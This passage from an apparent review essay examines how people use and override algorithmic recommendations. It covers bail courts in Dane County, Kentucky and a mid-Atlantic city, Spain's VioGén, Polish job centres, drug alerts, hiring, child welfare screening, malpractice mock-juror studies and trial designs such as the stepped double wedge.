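Imai and colleagues tested whether the scores in earlier cases had affected the Dane County judge's later decisions, and found no evidence that they had. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not detect the problem they describe. The test in effect compares different orderings of the scored and unscored cases, but about half of the cases have a score in every ordering. If the judge was responding to that overall share, the order would make almost no difference.

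Raji and Liu then used the trial's data to simulate other ways of allocating the scores. The estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but barely changed for white men. However, they assumed in the simulation that judges behave in the way they were worried about, and the data included only 154 non-white women. The simulation therefore shows how wrong a trial's estimate could be if judges behave this way, but it is not evidence that the Dane County judge did.

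A judge might also learn from the printouts which kinds of defendants the tool rates as risky, and apply the same reasoning to cases without a printout. Decisions in the two groups of cases would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. One solution is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some judges always see the advice and others never do. The Dane County trial could not do this because it had only one judge.

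### Four effects instead of one

A randomised trial can still mislead if it is short, because a tool may affect someone differently on the first day than after a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) therefore defines four effects at a given time. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, doctors who have never had the tool make 70 correct decisions out of 100. Doctors who get it for the first time that month make 78, doctors who have had it throughout make 74, and doctors who had it until that month and then lost it make 67.

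- The **immediate effect** compares first-time users with people who have never had the tool: 78 − 70 = +8.
- The **habituation effect** compares long-time users with first-time users: 74 − 78 = −4.
- The **global effect** compares people who have always had the tool with people who never have: 74 − 70 = +4. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it: 67 − 70 = −3.

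A trial that measured only the global effect would show a modest benefit. It would not show that the benefit has halved with use, or that the doctors would now do worse than before if the system went down. The remedy also depends on how the effect changes with use. If a tool does harm at first but helps experienced users, practice on past cases before launch might prevent the early harm. If the benefit fades, users may be accepting or ignoring too much of the advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Records of which recommendations users followed, and whether each recommendation was right, would also help.

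To measure all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to different start and stop dates. A version with three periods needs six groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | tool | tool | tool |
| Never | no tool | no tool | no tool |
| Starts in period 2 | no tool | tool | tool |
| Starts in period 3 | no tool | no tool | tool |
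| Stops in period 2 | tool | no tool | no tool |
| Stops in period 3 | tool | tool | no tool |

In period 3, for example, the habituation effect is the difference between the "always" group and the group that has just started. The skilling effect is the difference between the group that has just stopped and the "never" group. All the groups work in the same period, so a change in the patients or the season affects them equally. An ordinary stepped wedge trial has only staggered starts, so it cannot show what happens when people lose the tool.

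Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 examined how the effect changes with repeated use or whether it lasts after people lose the assistance, and only 68 took place in real work. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI research tool collected the data and one person checked them, correcting 36 entries about these later effects.

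The double wedge design needs many people because it spreads them over many groups. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a tool whose users grow more inclined to agree with it over time. Randomising individual cases gave a biased estimate of the global effect, but the double wedge estimate varied more by chance. If repeated use could raise agreement by up to 10 percentage points, the double wedge was more accurate overall only with about 830 or more decision-makers. If the rise could reach 20 points, about 175 were enough. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. A small hospital that only wants to know the global effect may therefore do better with a simpler design, even if people adapt.

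In the simulations, when a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and repeated use can raise agreement by 20 points, a long trial that shows the advice in half of the cases understates the gain in accuracy by about 6 points. Growing automation bias therefore improves decisions in this model. But the model assumes that people are equally likely to agree with the tool whether it is right or wrong. If people had been overriding mainly its mistakes, growing agreement could make their decisions worse.

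### Ethical and practical limits

Harvard's ethics board approved the Dane County trial, and the judge made every decision. But defendants with a new-crime score of 5 were 13 percentage points less likely to get a signature bond if their case number was even, which meant the judge was given the score. That is uncomfortable, but without a trial the county would probably have given the judge the score in every case, with the same effect on twice as many people and no way to measure it. The argument for randomising is strongest when nobody knows whether a tool helps and weakens as evidence builds up, so researchers need a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

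Trials also take a long time. Dane County began reviewing pretrial practices in 2014, started to implement the PSA in December 2016 and received the final results in January 2024, according to *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024). Without waiting for those results, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, as announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). A similar trial for two Iowa counties allowed two years for randomisation and two more for follow-up, according to a document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019).

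A delay of several years matters less for a points table such as the PSA than for software that changes every few months. Wang and Baiocchi's methods assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial. If a hospital updates its tool partway through, the result mixes the effects of two versions, but if it keeps the old version, the tool may be outdated by the time the trial ends. Language models are even harder to test this way because their output depends on what each user types and may adapt to that user over time.

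Rare outcomes are another obstacle. Only 109 of the 1,891 defendants in Imai and colleagues' data committed a new violent crime, too few for the first-year data to reveal a modest change in violence. Doctors in a trial can also affect each other's results. A doctor without the tool may hear about its recommendations from a colleague who has it, and if doctors with the tool send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for everyone else's patients. Researchers can limit this by randomising whole hospitals instead of individual doctors, but then they need many hospitals.

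Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. An organisation that cannot install a tool or train its staff everywhere at once can choose who goes first by lottery. The staff still waiting then form a fair comparison group, and nobody waits longer for the tool than the roll-out required anyway.

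## How often do people overrule recommendations, and are they right to?

When the Dane County judge saw a recommendation, the final decision went against it about a quarter of the time. Elsewhere the recorded rate ranges from under 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The rates vary partly because people do treat their software differently, and partly because researchers differ in what they count as a recommendation.

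### Job centres, police stations and prescriptions

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a points system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. The software proposed a group from the answers to 24 questions, and the caseworker could accept or change it. Early statistics showed that caseworkers changed just under 1 per cent of results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, put the rate below 4 per cent.

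Both figures miss cases where caseworkers disagreed by changing the answers behind the score. Caseworkers entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves, so one who disliked the likely result could pick different answers and then accept the new score. A count of overrides would record this as agreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some caseworkers changed answers in this way. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) likewise describes clerks who adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected.

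Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about the case (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). The software then returns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets, and officers can raise that level by hand. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona for the finding that officers left the level unchanged 95 per cent of the time. Eticas also writes that 95 per cent of officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim because a few officers could have made most of the changes.

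The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) repeated the audit's 95 per cent figure and noted that the audit had relied on limited data. In 2024 officials still put acceptance at about 95 per cent, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The interior ministry introduced a new version of the software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, with a new operating protocol to follow in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. The old figure may not describe how officers treat the new version.

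Doctors appear to override many of the warnings they get from prescribing software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) counted 82,889 overrides of 157,483 alerts, or 53 per cent. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions.

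These rates have a different denominator from the Polish and Spanish ones. The Polish software proposed a group for everybody, including people the caseworker would have put in that group anyway. A drug alert appears only when the software flags something the doctor has just ordered, so every alert begins as a disagreement. The outpatient alerts in the 2014 study came from about 2 million prescriptions. If prescriptions without an alert count as agreement, doctors overruled the software on about 4 per cent of the total, which is close to the Polish figure.

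| Setting | Share overridden | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres, 2014–2019 | under 1% (early figures); under 4% (later study) | all proposed groups |
| Spanish police, 2014 study | about 5% | all risk levels |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic US city, 2016–2020 | 18% | all recommendations |
| Bail in Dane County, first year of the trial | 24.5% | recommendations the judge saw |
| Drug alerts, outpatients, 2014 study | 53% | alerts (about 4% of prescriptions) |
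| Drug alerts, inpatients, 2018 study | 73% | allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts |

The switch rate would allow a fairer comparison. For the outpatient alerts it was 47 per cent, but nobody can calculate it for Poland or Spain, because caseworkers and police officers did not record a first answer.

### Equal rates, unequal judgment

Nanji and colleagues also had reviewers check a sample of the outpatient overrides against written criteria and the patients' charts. The reviewers judged 53 per cent of them appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, yet the reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

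A hospital that monitored only override rates would see no difference between the two kinds of alert. Pushing both rates down would make prescribing safer for kidney patients but waste a lot of effort on allergy alerts. The reviewers gave opinions on whether the doctor had a good reason to override, which are weak evidence of how many patients were harmed.

The evidence is weaker for VioGén. The New York Times report cites a review of 98 homicide victims, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. That count doesn't show how many of the 55 ratings officers could have recognised as too low at the time, though in hindsight they should have raised all of them. If most women in the system have low ratings, many victims will come from that group even when the ratings are reasonably accurate, and raising every low rating would leave less protection for the women at highest risk. Judging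 the officers' decisions would require knowing what information they had in the 55 cases and in the far larger number of low-rated cases that did not end in a killing.

### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to assess whether overrides are right. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of the total.

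Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues count people as detained if they stayed in jail because they did not pay bail, so some of the 12 per cent may be cases in which the judge expected the defendant to pay and go home.

Comparing the judges' raw results with the algorithm's would be unfair, because judges differ in strictness. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before trial), whether or not that judge is any good at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

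effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or get arrested, a misconduct rate of 15 per cent. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 10 of those would have missed court or been arrested, its rate is 12.5 per cent, and the judge's discretion has added 2.5 percentage points. This difference can arise only when the judge and the algorithm rank defendants' risk differently, so a judge who was stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranked defendants in the same order would score zero.

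The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues get round it by comparing judges, whom the court assigned more or less at random within a given shift. For example, among people whose scores fall below some cut-off, judges who release 80 per cent might see a misconduct rate of 12 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent might see 13 per cent. Extending that line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14 per cent for the whole group. Repeating this for a range of cut-offs estimates the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

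This method assumes that the line keeps its shape up to a release rate of 100 per cent. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually had to be extended only a little. The method doesn't require lenient judges to release everyone whom strict ones would. That assumption would be hard to defend in this city, where judges with similar release rates had very different misconduct rates.

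On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), about 15 per cent of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, they repeat the 90 and 10 per cent figures and describe the overrides of "most" judges as no better than random.

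The comparison with chance is the most quotable of these results but also the least certain. The estimated share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all of them. The comparison relies on an estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everybody, compared with 15.9 per cent of those the judges did release. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those jailed would have misbehaved, which would mean that the people the judges jailed were, on the whole, less likely to misbehave than the people they released. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the rate among jailed defendants could be anything from zero to about 20 per cent. At the upper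 end of that range, the judges did somewhat better than chance.

Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. But the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people who came before the court.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and making the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

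### What the better judges did

The 10 per cent who did better would be about six judges. The standard error on the 90 per cent is 6.1 points, so that figure alone doesn't rule out the possibility that no judge beat the algorithm. There is stronger evidence that the differences between judges were consistent and not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was 1 point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second.

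To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges who, based on the data, were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contained everyone else, so it could include judges who were probably worse than the algorithm. Even so, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

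Stronger and weaker judges overrode the software equally often, at the same levels of risk, and for defendants who looked alike on everything the software considered. The difference in their performance therefore probably came from how they used information the software didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's habits that predicted whom the judges would release, using only the information available to the software. Stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that whatever else they considered helped them, while weaker judges did worse than theirs.

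Some of the private information was on the report that every judge received. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was very informative about risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people with an aggravating factor noted by a court officer, such as a threat to a witness, although both predicted misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

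Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though a different judge had usually released that defendant. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The stronger judges' release rate barely changed.

Some of the stronger judges' advantage may not come from better prediction. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, whereas weaker judges more often set cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent some missed court dates and arrests, the stronger judges got better results partly because they ordered them. In the comparison at equal release rates, the whole advantage would look like skill at choosing whom to release. A court that retrained its staff to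 assess risk without also paying for treatment places might therefore not get the same results.

It would also be hard for a court to let only its good judges override recommendations. Years of experience, party and gender did not predict who was in the stronger group. Former police officers were less likely to be in it, but this was one of several characteristics tested, so it may be a chance result. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to grade individual judges, even with about 600 cases per judge on average.

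### Managers and merchants

Employers can measure overrides more easily because they learn how the people they hire perform, though not how the people they reject would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the rating, and the researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

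Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If they had made these exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers'. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error. Some exceptions might have traded a shorter stay for higher output, but the researchers found no sign of this where they had data on output.

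Frequent overriding was a sign of poor judgment in the hiring study, but not among the bail judges. A firm might therefore gain from limiting how often managers overrule recommendations, while a similar limit in the bail court would have restrained strong and weak judges alike.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the value of overrides at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule its software's stocking decisions. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased it for products in the growth stage, whose sales were still growing.

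This pattern makes sense if the software learns from past sales. It has plenty of data on a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years, so a merchant's hunch adds mostly noise. For a part that fits a recent car model, there is almost no sales history, and the merchant may know how many of those cars are about to come out of warranty. The retailer could keep much of the benefit of human judgment by allowing overrides only for newer products. The result is also better evidence about where overrides help than any comparison between a court and a shop, because the same merchants were overruling the same software for both older and newer products.

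### Screeners who noticed a fault

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports with the highest scores.

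For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some inputs to the scores, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the ones the software should have shown. Although nobody had told screeners which scores to distrust, they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when going against it required approval.

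These results are much more encouraging than those from laboratory experiments with planted errors. The screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a score that ignored a known history could look odd to them. Similarly, radiologists resisted wrong advice best when they could check it.

This result is often used to defend human oversight, but it supports a narrower claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the screeners against a correctly working version of the same software. They showed that people can notice a malfunction, which is a good reason to keep them involved. It does not follow that the same people improve on the software when it works properly, and the evidence on bail judges suggests that they may not.

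In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues looked at a different benefit in the same county, using four years of screening decisions and interviews with the workers. If the county had followed the score alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for what they took to be the software's limitations.

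The 20-point gap is hypothetical because the county never let the score decide alone, and its size depends on what score would have triggered an investigation automatically. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, because workers could narrow it by missing Black children who are in danger or by investigating white families needlessly. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear-cut than those on disparity.

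Overrides also don't reduce racial disparities in every setting. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. Only about a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm would have had. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have a smaller gap, which suggests that fairness and accuracy did not conflict, at least in that court.

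### Why overrides help in one place and do harm in another

The people in these studies differed greatly in how much they knew that the software didn't. The bail judges usually decided from the printed report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked no questions. Such a system lets judges override recommendations without much of the information that would justify doing so. The Dane County judge, who had more information, imposed less needless bail than the algorithm would have.

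However, extra information seems to help people overrule recommendations well only if they know which of the extra facts predict the outcome. Hiring managers could consider more about an applicant than a test result, but they still chose worse when they departed from it. The weaker bail judges had the same report as the stronger ones, and bail judges rarely get the feedback they need to learn which facts are predictive.

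Whether people are right to overrule a tool also depends on how good the tool is. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, and the more sophisticated model would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points. A judge of ordinary ability might do worse by overruling that tool but better by overruling a weaker one, as Griffin and colleagues suspected Dane County's was. Similarly, the Allegheny screeners did well during a malfunction, but they might not do as well against a better model.

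These findings all assume that the researchers measured what the decision was for. The bail study is unusually strong on this point because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge could not call an override a success because releasing a risky defendant saved the defendant's job. Profit is also a reasonable measure of the merchants' decisions, since they work for a company that wants profit, but an experiment could miss customers who later go elsewhere because a shop did not have their part.

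In child protection, it is harder to tell whether people are right to overrule a recommendation. The Allegheny score predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which is not a direct measure of harm. If officials remove Black children more readily than white children in the same circumstances, the score will reflect that bias. A screener who corrects for it will look less accurate, because accuracy is measured against those same removal decisions.

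In Poland, there was no right answer against which to check caseworkers' overrides. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60 per cent of unemployed people would fall into the middle group, which got the most help, and it did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. A caseworker who moved someone into that group was therefore disagreeing with a budget decision rather than a forecast. Researchers could still have checked whether the people caseworkers moved found jobs sooner than similar people left where the software had put them, which would have been more informative than counting the overrides.

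## Why do professionals defer to a recommendation or refuse it?

At work, people have reasons to follow or reject a recommendation besides whether they think it is correct. They may face blame or a lawsuit if the decision goes wrong, and checking the advice takes time they need for other cases. Participants in most laboratory experiments face little of this pressure.

### Who takes the blame

A recommendation usually comes with a prediction, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed a decision. In Kentucky, bail judges had predictions before they had recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout, court officers used the same checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24, and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011,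 a new state law added a recommendation not to demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override it with a few words, such as "flight risk".

Before the law, 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the state made no recommendation. But the law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to the risk level rather than the recommendation.

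To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it. After the law, those below were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law the gap was 6.5 points, partly because judges heard a different label and partly because more of the defendants above the line had felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. If the label caused all of the earlier gap, hearing it in the remaining cases would explain about 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points to a rate of 16 per cent just above the cut-off, which means it raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

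Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits an offence. Suppose a judge loses 10 units of reputation in the outcry over such an offence, and 1 unit on average by demanding money, because some defendants can't pay and stay in jail. The judge will demand money whenever the risk of an offence is above 10 per cent. If pointing to the state's recommendation of leniency halves the loss from the outcry, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk then no longer has to pay, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

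The study did not measure blame, and other explanations fit too. Judges may have wanted to do what the legislature asked, or found it a nuisance to give a reason. There is stronger evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without telling the judge anything new. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low-risk.

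Whoever sets the cut-off for a recommendation has some power over the decisions. Kentucky recommended leniency, meaning no money bail, for 90 per cent of defendants at a time when judges were lenient with 32 per cent. With a lower cut-off, the state would have recommended leniency for far fewer people on the same scores. But judges still demanded money in about half of the cases where the state advised against it.

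If following a recommendation protects a judge from blame, rejecting a recommendation to detain someone should be risky, especially when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

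A judge who fears voters has a reason to jail risky defendants with or without software, so part of this change may be general harshness. The same fear could also lead the judge to reject a recommendation to release, since mistaken releases are the errors voters hear about.

### The risk of a lawsuit

Doctors face a similar pressure from malpractice law. In November 2026 Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on experiments with mock jurors. The main one, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and others, appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They had 652 people read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions, chosen at random, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist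 misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

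Radiologists who rejected a correct AI alert fared worse with jurors than radiologists who had no AI, by 16.6 percentage points in one case and 13.5 in the other. Agreeing with an AI that had also missed the problem did not significantly protect them unless the jurors learned how rarely its all-clears were wrong. Legal pressure therefore gives radiologists a reason to act on alerts but much less reason to trust an all-clear. Bernstein told Bettelheim that doctors might order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

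Jurors may be reacting to apparent carelessness as much as to the radiologist's disagreement with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors in which the radiologist always rejected a correct alert about a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it before and after the alert and missed the bleed both times.

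Advice about treatment raises a further problem, because an AI may recommend something unusual. In an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, US adults judged a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples in the United States and Germany. The 1,202 Americans rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. Their average ratings, arranged by what the patient received, were:

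| Treatment given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice added 0.42 points whichever treatment the doctor gave. In the 2021 results it added 1.22 points for both treatments, so AI advice may protect doctors less than it used to, although the two studies recruited people through different panels and excluded many of them. A doctor who rejects standard advice loses points both for departing from usual practice and for going against the AI. When the AI recommends something unusual, a doctor who accepts gains points for following the AI but loses them for departing from usual practice, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice.

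German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the researchers also asked 248 German doctors to judge the case. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated a colleague who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it (5.31 against 6.03).

These studies all measured what other people think of a doctor who disagrees with AI, not whether doctors change their decisions as a result. Some plausibly do. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress for over 52 per cent of respondents. But real juries hear competing experts, most claims settle, and courts have set few precedents on AI, so a doctor's guess about the legal risk could be well above or below the level suggested by the mock jurors' responses.

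### Responsibility and experience

Responsibility can also make people refuse advice. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 154 volunteers from the computer support staff of a large Indian technology company. Each had four hours to resolve eight help requests, such as a login failure, four with the old manual system and four with a new tool. The tool listed likely solutions and carried out the one the worker chose. Its first suggestion was right about 90 per cent of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

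Only workers with between three and ten years of experience solved significantly more requests with the tool than without it. Those with three years or less did worse with it, and those with ten years or more did about the same. The newest and most senior workers often rejected correct suggestions by setting the request aside to solve by hand later.

Newer and senior workers seem to have set requests aside for different reasons. Newer workers tended to set aside harder requests, and said in interviews that they couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right. Senior workers set aside easy and hard requests alike, even though they were probably the best able to use the tool. When they did go ahead with a request in it, they were the most likely to solve it. They said in interviews that they understood how one system affected another, and that they would have to answer for it if an automated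 fix brought down an important server. One of them said that an inexperienced employee would never think of that.

Allen and Choudhury treat this account of motives as exploratory. Their scoring may also make caution look worse than it was, because it counted a request that a worker set aside as unsolved, although at work somebody would have solved it by hand. If the tool is right nine times in ten and a worker can't tell which suggestions are wrong, refusing them all is better only if a wrong fix does more than nine times as much harm as the delay. That is unlikely for a forgotten password but quite possible for a company's main server.

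The Kentucky judges and the senior support staff both had to answer for their mistakes, yet they reacted to advice in opposite ways. A likely reason is that they expected different consequences for following bad advice. A judge who followed the recommendation could point to the legislature, while a technician who ran the wrong fix could hardly excuse it to the company by blaming the software. Allen and Choudhury cite a similar finding that experienced radiologists, who are legally responsible for their diagnoses, ignored AI advice when they could not examine the reasoning behind it.

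### The effort of checking

Even someone who fears no blame may follow advice because it saves work. In Dell'Acqua's simple model, from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a person can either make an effort and be sure of the right answer, or skip the effort and accept the software's answer. Checking is worthwhile for the person only if the chance of an error outweighs the effort.

Suppose an employee finds checking worth the effort only when the software has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the software is right 75 per cent of the time, the employee checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it improves to 85 per cent, the employee stops checking and gets 15 per cent of cases wrong, so better software leads to worse decisions. The employee is still behaving sensibly, because checking takes their own effort while the employer bears the consequences of mistakes.

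In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés and chose candidates for a job that required mathematics. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and knew which kind they had. Those with better AI spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. They were also less accurate than those with weaker AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

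The finding about effort is more convincing than the one about accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the good one. The weaker AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and the good one 85 per cent, which recruiters would have matched by always following it. They evidently still overrode it often, and this made them less accurate.

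Recruiters working alone were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which also undermines the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer. Collins adds that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes". It is therefore unclear what made the recruiters relax, and Collins doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate.

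### Advice that seems to add nothing

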